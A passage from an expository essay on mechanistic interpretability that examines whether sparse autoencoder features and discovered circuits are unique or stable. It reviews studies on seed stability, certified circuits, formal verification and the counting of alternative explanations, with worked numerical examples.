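The rows of $M^{-1}W$ are therefore another set of parts that fits just as well. Take the small matrix that split earlier into the parts $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,1,3)$, and let

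$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new parts are $(2,0,-3)$ and $(0,1,3)$. The activation $(2,1,0)$ was one unit of the first original part and is now the sum of one unit of each new part. The reconstruction error is zero for both sets, so it can't be used to choose between them.

To choose between such sets, a method has to add a constraint. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, describe several methods as one factorisation problem with different constraints. The algebra above shows how much freedom each constraint leaves when the factorisation is exact:

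| Constraint | Method | Freedom that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each row of $A$ contains one part only | Clustering, as in ACE | The order of the parts |
| Parts have length 1 and are at right angles | Principal component analysis | Any rotation, until the method also requires uncorrelated amounts with different variances, which leaves only order and sign |
| No negative entries | Non-negative factorisation, as in CRAFT | Order and scale if each part has a row and a channel to itself, and sometimes more if not |
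| Few active parts in each row | Sparse autoencoders | Features that usually occur together can merge or mix |

In the small matrix, each part does have a position and a channel to itself, so non-negativity leaves only one answer, apart from the order and scale of the parts. If the data held only the activations $(2,2,3)$ and $(4,3,3)$, which both contain both parts, then $(2,1.5,1.5)$ and $(0,1,3)$ would fit as well as the original parts, also without negative numbers. In the full matrix, sparsity favours the original parts because they need five non-zero amounts, while these mixed parts need seven.

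### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Because a program's answer can also depend on its random starting point, Fel and colleagues ran each dictionary method four times on the same activations from vision models and changed only the seed. To compare two dictionaries, they scaled every direction to length 1 and paired the directions so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. In simplified notation, for dictionaries of $k$ directions,

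$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

where $\pi$ is the pairing. Identical dictionaries score 1. Sparse autoencoders that keep a fixed number of active entries scored about 0.5 on DINOv2, a vision transformer. Older dictionary methods were more stable but rebuilt the activations less accurately. Changing 5 or 10 per cent of the data had a similar effect to changing the seed.

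As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues take a score of 0.5 to mean that half the concepts reappear in a new run and unrelated ones replace the other half. The score would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. In one example, the closest match in another run to the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a cosine of 0.58.

Runs can also score low on stability when they find the same subspace but different directions within it. Suppose one run finds the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another finds $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. Their stability is about 0.71, but the two pairs span the same plane. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that, in practice, single features vary between runs while the subspaces they occupy recur. In that case, the subspace is a more reliable candidate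 for a working part than any one direction in it.

Fel and colleagues address this instability by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the activations are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the direction $(1,1)$ is allowed but $(3,-1)$ is not. This made the dictionaries about as stable as those from older methods. A relaxed version, which permits small departures from the rule, also reconstructed the activations as accurately as standard autoencoders. It did better than standard autoencoders in two tests with partly known answers, one on recovering directions that a classifier uses and the other on separating artificial mixtures of images.

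The rule limits which directions can be chosen and may exclude the right one. If fur never appears without an animal's outline, every average of activations that contains fur also contains the outline, so the rule excludes a direction for fur alone. Every run might then produce the same mixture of fur and outline.

### Contribution modes with different seeds

Melander and colleagues tested the stability of CODEC's modes in four blocks of a 50-layer ResNet. They retrained the sparse autoencoder with other seeds and settings and compared the results with the standard version. Changing the seed gave nearly identical results in every block. Dictionaries with no more modes than channels were less stable in the later blocks. Lowering the threshold for active modes caused moderate changes, mainly in the middle blocks.

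But they compared sums of modes rather than individual modes. For each class, they added up all the modes that correlated with it above 0.2, or took the most correlated one if none did. Suppose one run finds the modes $(2,2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,2,2)$ for a class, and another finds $(2,0,2,0)$ and $(0,2,0,2)$. Both sums are $(2,2,2,2)$, so the runs agree perfectly by this measure, even though every mode in one run has a cosine of only 0.5 with every mode in the other.

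The seed tests therefore support claims about which channels matter for a class. The ablation results are consistent with this, since the effect of removing modes was about equally specific to the target class whichever seed the autoencoder used. It is still unknown whether a particular mode, such as one for shiny wood, would reappear in a second run. The tests also used the same network and images throughout.

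### Voting over random subsets of the images

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, study what happens when the example images change. Their method, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, works with any circuit search that takes a set of images and returns a list of components, such as channels:

1. Delete each image at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
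2. Run the search on the images that remain, and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count the share of runs that selected each component.
4. Certify a component as part of the circuit if its share is above a threshold $\tau$, and as outside the circuit if the share of runs that left it out is above $\tau$.
5. Abstain on all other components, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

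The program estimates each share from a sample, so it requires a safety margin, chosen to give 99.9 per cent confidence that all its certified decisions hold.

The guarantee rests on a short argument. Suppose someone changes $r$ of the images by adding, removing or replacing them. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, the random deletion removes every image involved, and the search then sees exactly what it would have seen without the change. The change can therefore lower a component's share by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $\tau-(1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r})\ge 0.5$. The largest whole number that satisfies this is the certified radius:

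$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

With $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$, the fraction is $\log 0.55/\log 0.9\approx 5.67$, so $r=5$. A share of 0.95 can fall to about 0.54 after five changes, which is still a majority, but to about 0.48 after six.

Anani and colleagues prove that each certified component keeps its majority within this radius. They also state that the certified circuit stays the same, but their proof does not establish this. A component with a share of 0.54 has a majority but is below the threshold of 0.95, so a new run on the changed images could abstain on it and leave it out.

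The guarantee also does not establish that the circuit is the network's true mechanism. The program that always returns channels 1 to 10 would have all ten certified, because they would win every vote. If a real search always selects the wrong channels, certification makes that selection look reliable.

A large radius requires many images. With 50 images and a deletion probability of 0.9, the search uses about five at a time. For their main tests on images, Anani and colleagues used a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20 images and gives a radius of only 1. With 1,000 images per class, they reached a radius of 59, and the certified circuits still outperformed uncertified ones on every data set.

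### Results on ResNet-101

The main vision experiment used ResNet-101 and 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each. Circuits were drawn from the 3,840 channels output by the network's four stages. The underlying search ranked channels by their relevance to the class and kept the top fraction in each stage. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit by setting all other channels to zero and measuring accuracy on images of the circuit's class.

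Besides ImageNet, they used four collections meant to be harder or unusual. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard classifiers misclassify, and ImageNet-C contains artificially degraded images, in this case blurred. OOD-CV shows objects in unfamiliar settings, poses and weather, and only six of its classes were available. They describe ImageNet-O as showing objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it is unclear what counts as a correct answer. The table gives the best accuracy over all circuit sizes, with the share of channels kept in brackets.

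| Test images | Full network | Uncertified circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70.0%) | 95% (33.6%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40.0%) | 94% (34.2%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40.0%) | 93% (26.9%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% (70.0%) | 92% (41.6%) |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% (70.0%) | 98% (41.7%) |

Certified circuits were smaller and more accurate on every collection. Anani and colleagues conclude that the abstained channels are often harmful because they respond to things that merely accompany the class. For the "digital watch" circuit, for example, many abstained channels responded to hands and wrists.

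As in CODEC's preservation test, however, the circuits may be biased towards their own class. This is a serious possibility when a circuit recognises 94 per cent of a set of images and the full network recognises only 7 per cent, and accuracy on the circuit's own class cannot rule it out. The ImageNet row has a further weakness, because Anani and colleagues used the same images to find and test those circuits.

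The improvement also depends on the underlying search method. When the search ranked channels by activation instead of relevance, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet only from 80 to 82 per cent. In a vision transformer, the best certified and uncertified circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

The stronger evidence of stability comes from finding circuits again on new, harder images. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than uncertified ones did, though not consistently on ImageNet-O. Anani and colleagues also repeated the certification with 40 seeds and found an average overlap of 0.973 (intersection over union). This is weaker evidence, because the seed changed only which images the program deleted, and averaging over 1,000 deletions would make any such result steady.

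### Proofs that cover every small change

*Certified Circuits* allows for changes to the list of images, but does not show that a circuit gives the same output as the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that the two outputs stay close for every image within a small distance of the examples.

A small example shows why testing sampled images is not enough. If the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and the circuit keeps only the first unit, the two agree at every positive input but differ by 0.2 at $-0.2$. Someone who sampled only positive inputs would call the circuit perfect. A verifier instead calculates bounds for a whole range of inputs at once, and for the range from $-0.2$ to $0.4$ it would show that the difference can reach 0.2.

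Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use an existing verifier to check whether any image in the permitted region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. A program starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still certify that no such image exists.

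They compared this with the same search using sampled images, in small networks for handwritten digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and aircraft taxiing. Only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, while all the certified circuits did, as the method ensures. The certified circuits were only slightly larger. In the object classifier, they averaged 19.2 filters, compared with 16.5 for sampling, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

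A second kind of proof concerns the values that replace removed components. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit's output to stay close to the network's for every value those components could take across a continuous range of images. Between 33 and 63 per cent of circuits found by replacing removed components with zero or with their average met this requirement. This is further evidence that an ablation result depends on the replacement values.

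These proofs establish much more about a circuit's output than any sample can. However, verifiers cannot yet handle networks of the size that most of this research studies, and agreement on outputs does not single out one circuit. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy network of six units and two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its output is the XOR of the units, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

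| Unit | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_3$ | $v_4$ | $v_5$ | $v_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1\oplus x_2$ | $x_1\oplus x_2$ | 0 |

The network always outputs $x_2$. Three circuits that share no units each match it on every possible input: $v_1$ alone, $v_2$ and $v_4$ together, and $v_3$ and $v_5$ together.

The smallest circuit is $v_1$ alone, but a search may not find it. A search that reaches $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ stops there because removing any one of them changes the output, even though removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together would leave a correct circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components never makes a correct circuit incorrect. They also prove that requiring both kinds of certificate guarantees this property under certain conditions, including that the values allowed for removed components may occur in any combination.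 Even then, two circuits can tie for smallest. For example, a network that outputs the larger of two identical units has two circuits of one unit each.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

A hand-made example shows that several circuits can coexist, but not that training produces them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks small enough to check exhaustively and asked whether the usual criteria identify a single explanation, a property they call identifiability.

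Méloux and colleagues tested all the circuits in a network that had learned XOR for two inputs, using two hidden layers of three units each, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a unit outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count values above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 0.75. Either reading can be consistent with the rest of the circuit. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 consistent readings.

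They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This result is stronger than the count of circuits because the test uses interventions and two different algorithms still passed it.

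The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

In a larger network that distinguished the digits 0 and 1, a search of only the last layers, which have three units each and a single output, found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these.

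The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits count as different even if one is just the other with a useless connection added, and a circuit passes if it gives the right answers, even if its output differs in size from the network's. But choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. A convolutional network also has to share its weights across positions and handle many classes, which might rule out some alternatives, but nobody has counted the alternatives in such a network. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why.

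### Evidence from language models

Two studies found many circuits for a single task in much larger networks, though these were transformer language models rather than convolutional networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 predicts which of two names completes a sentence. After finding one circuit, they searched for another, with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. Each circuit kept about 4 per cent of the model's connections and predicted the right name every time. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all those in either circuit.

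Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to perform the task. But another of their results suggests that the second circuit does not work independently of the first inside the full model. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, although the remainder contained all but 96 of the second circuit's connections. Either the 96 connections that the circuits share are essential to the second circuit, or other parts of the remainder interfere with it.

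In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found 75 circuits in five Pythia language models, all for copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They searched with separate sets of common and rare words, and repeated each search three times. The circuits differed in their connections, but circuits found with one set of words also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

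Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components. The tests found these separate mechanisms. In the Pythia models, the differences between circuits therefore seem to come mostly from the search, which picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. Chen and colleagues found much less overlap, perhaps because their search penalised overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating a search and keeping the connections that most runs select, much as Certified Circuits does with votes.

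### Whether several descriptions can all be right

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network needs an explanation that lets them do so, and more than one may work. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Hu and colleagues add that descriptions at several levels, such as single features and whole subspaces, may each capture part of a mechanism.

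This reply is convincing when the descriptions agree about the effect of every change one might make to the network. Two sets of directions that span the same plane can pass this test, because any change described with one set can also be described with the other. Different circuits often fail it. In the XOR network, if only $v_1$ mattered, switching off $v_2$ would have no effect, but it changes the output from $x_2$ to $x_1\oplus x_2$, which is wrong whenever $x_1$ is 1. The account based on $v_2$ and $v_4$ predicts that change correctly, but it also predicts that $v_3$ can be switched off safely, when doing so causes the same error. Each circuit reproduces the output perfectly on its own, but neither describes how the whole network produces it.
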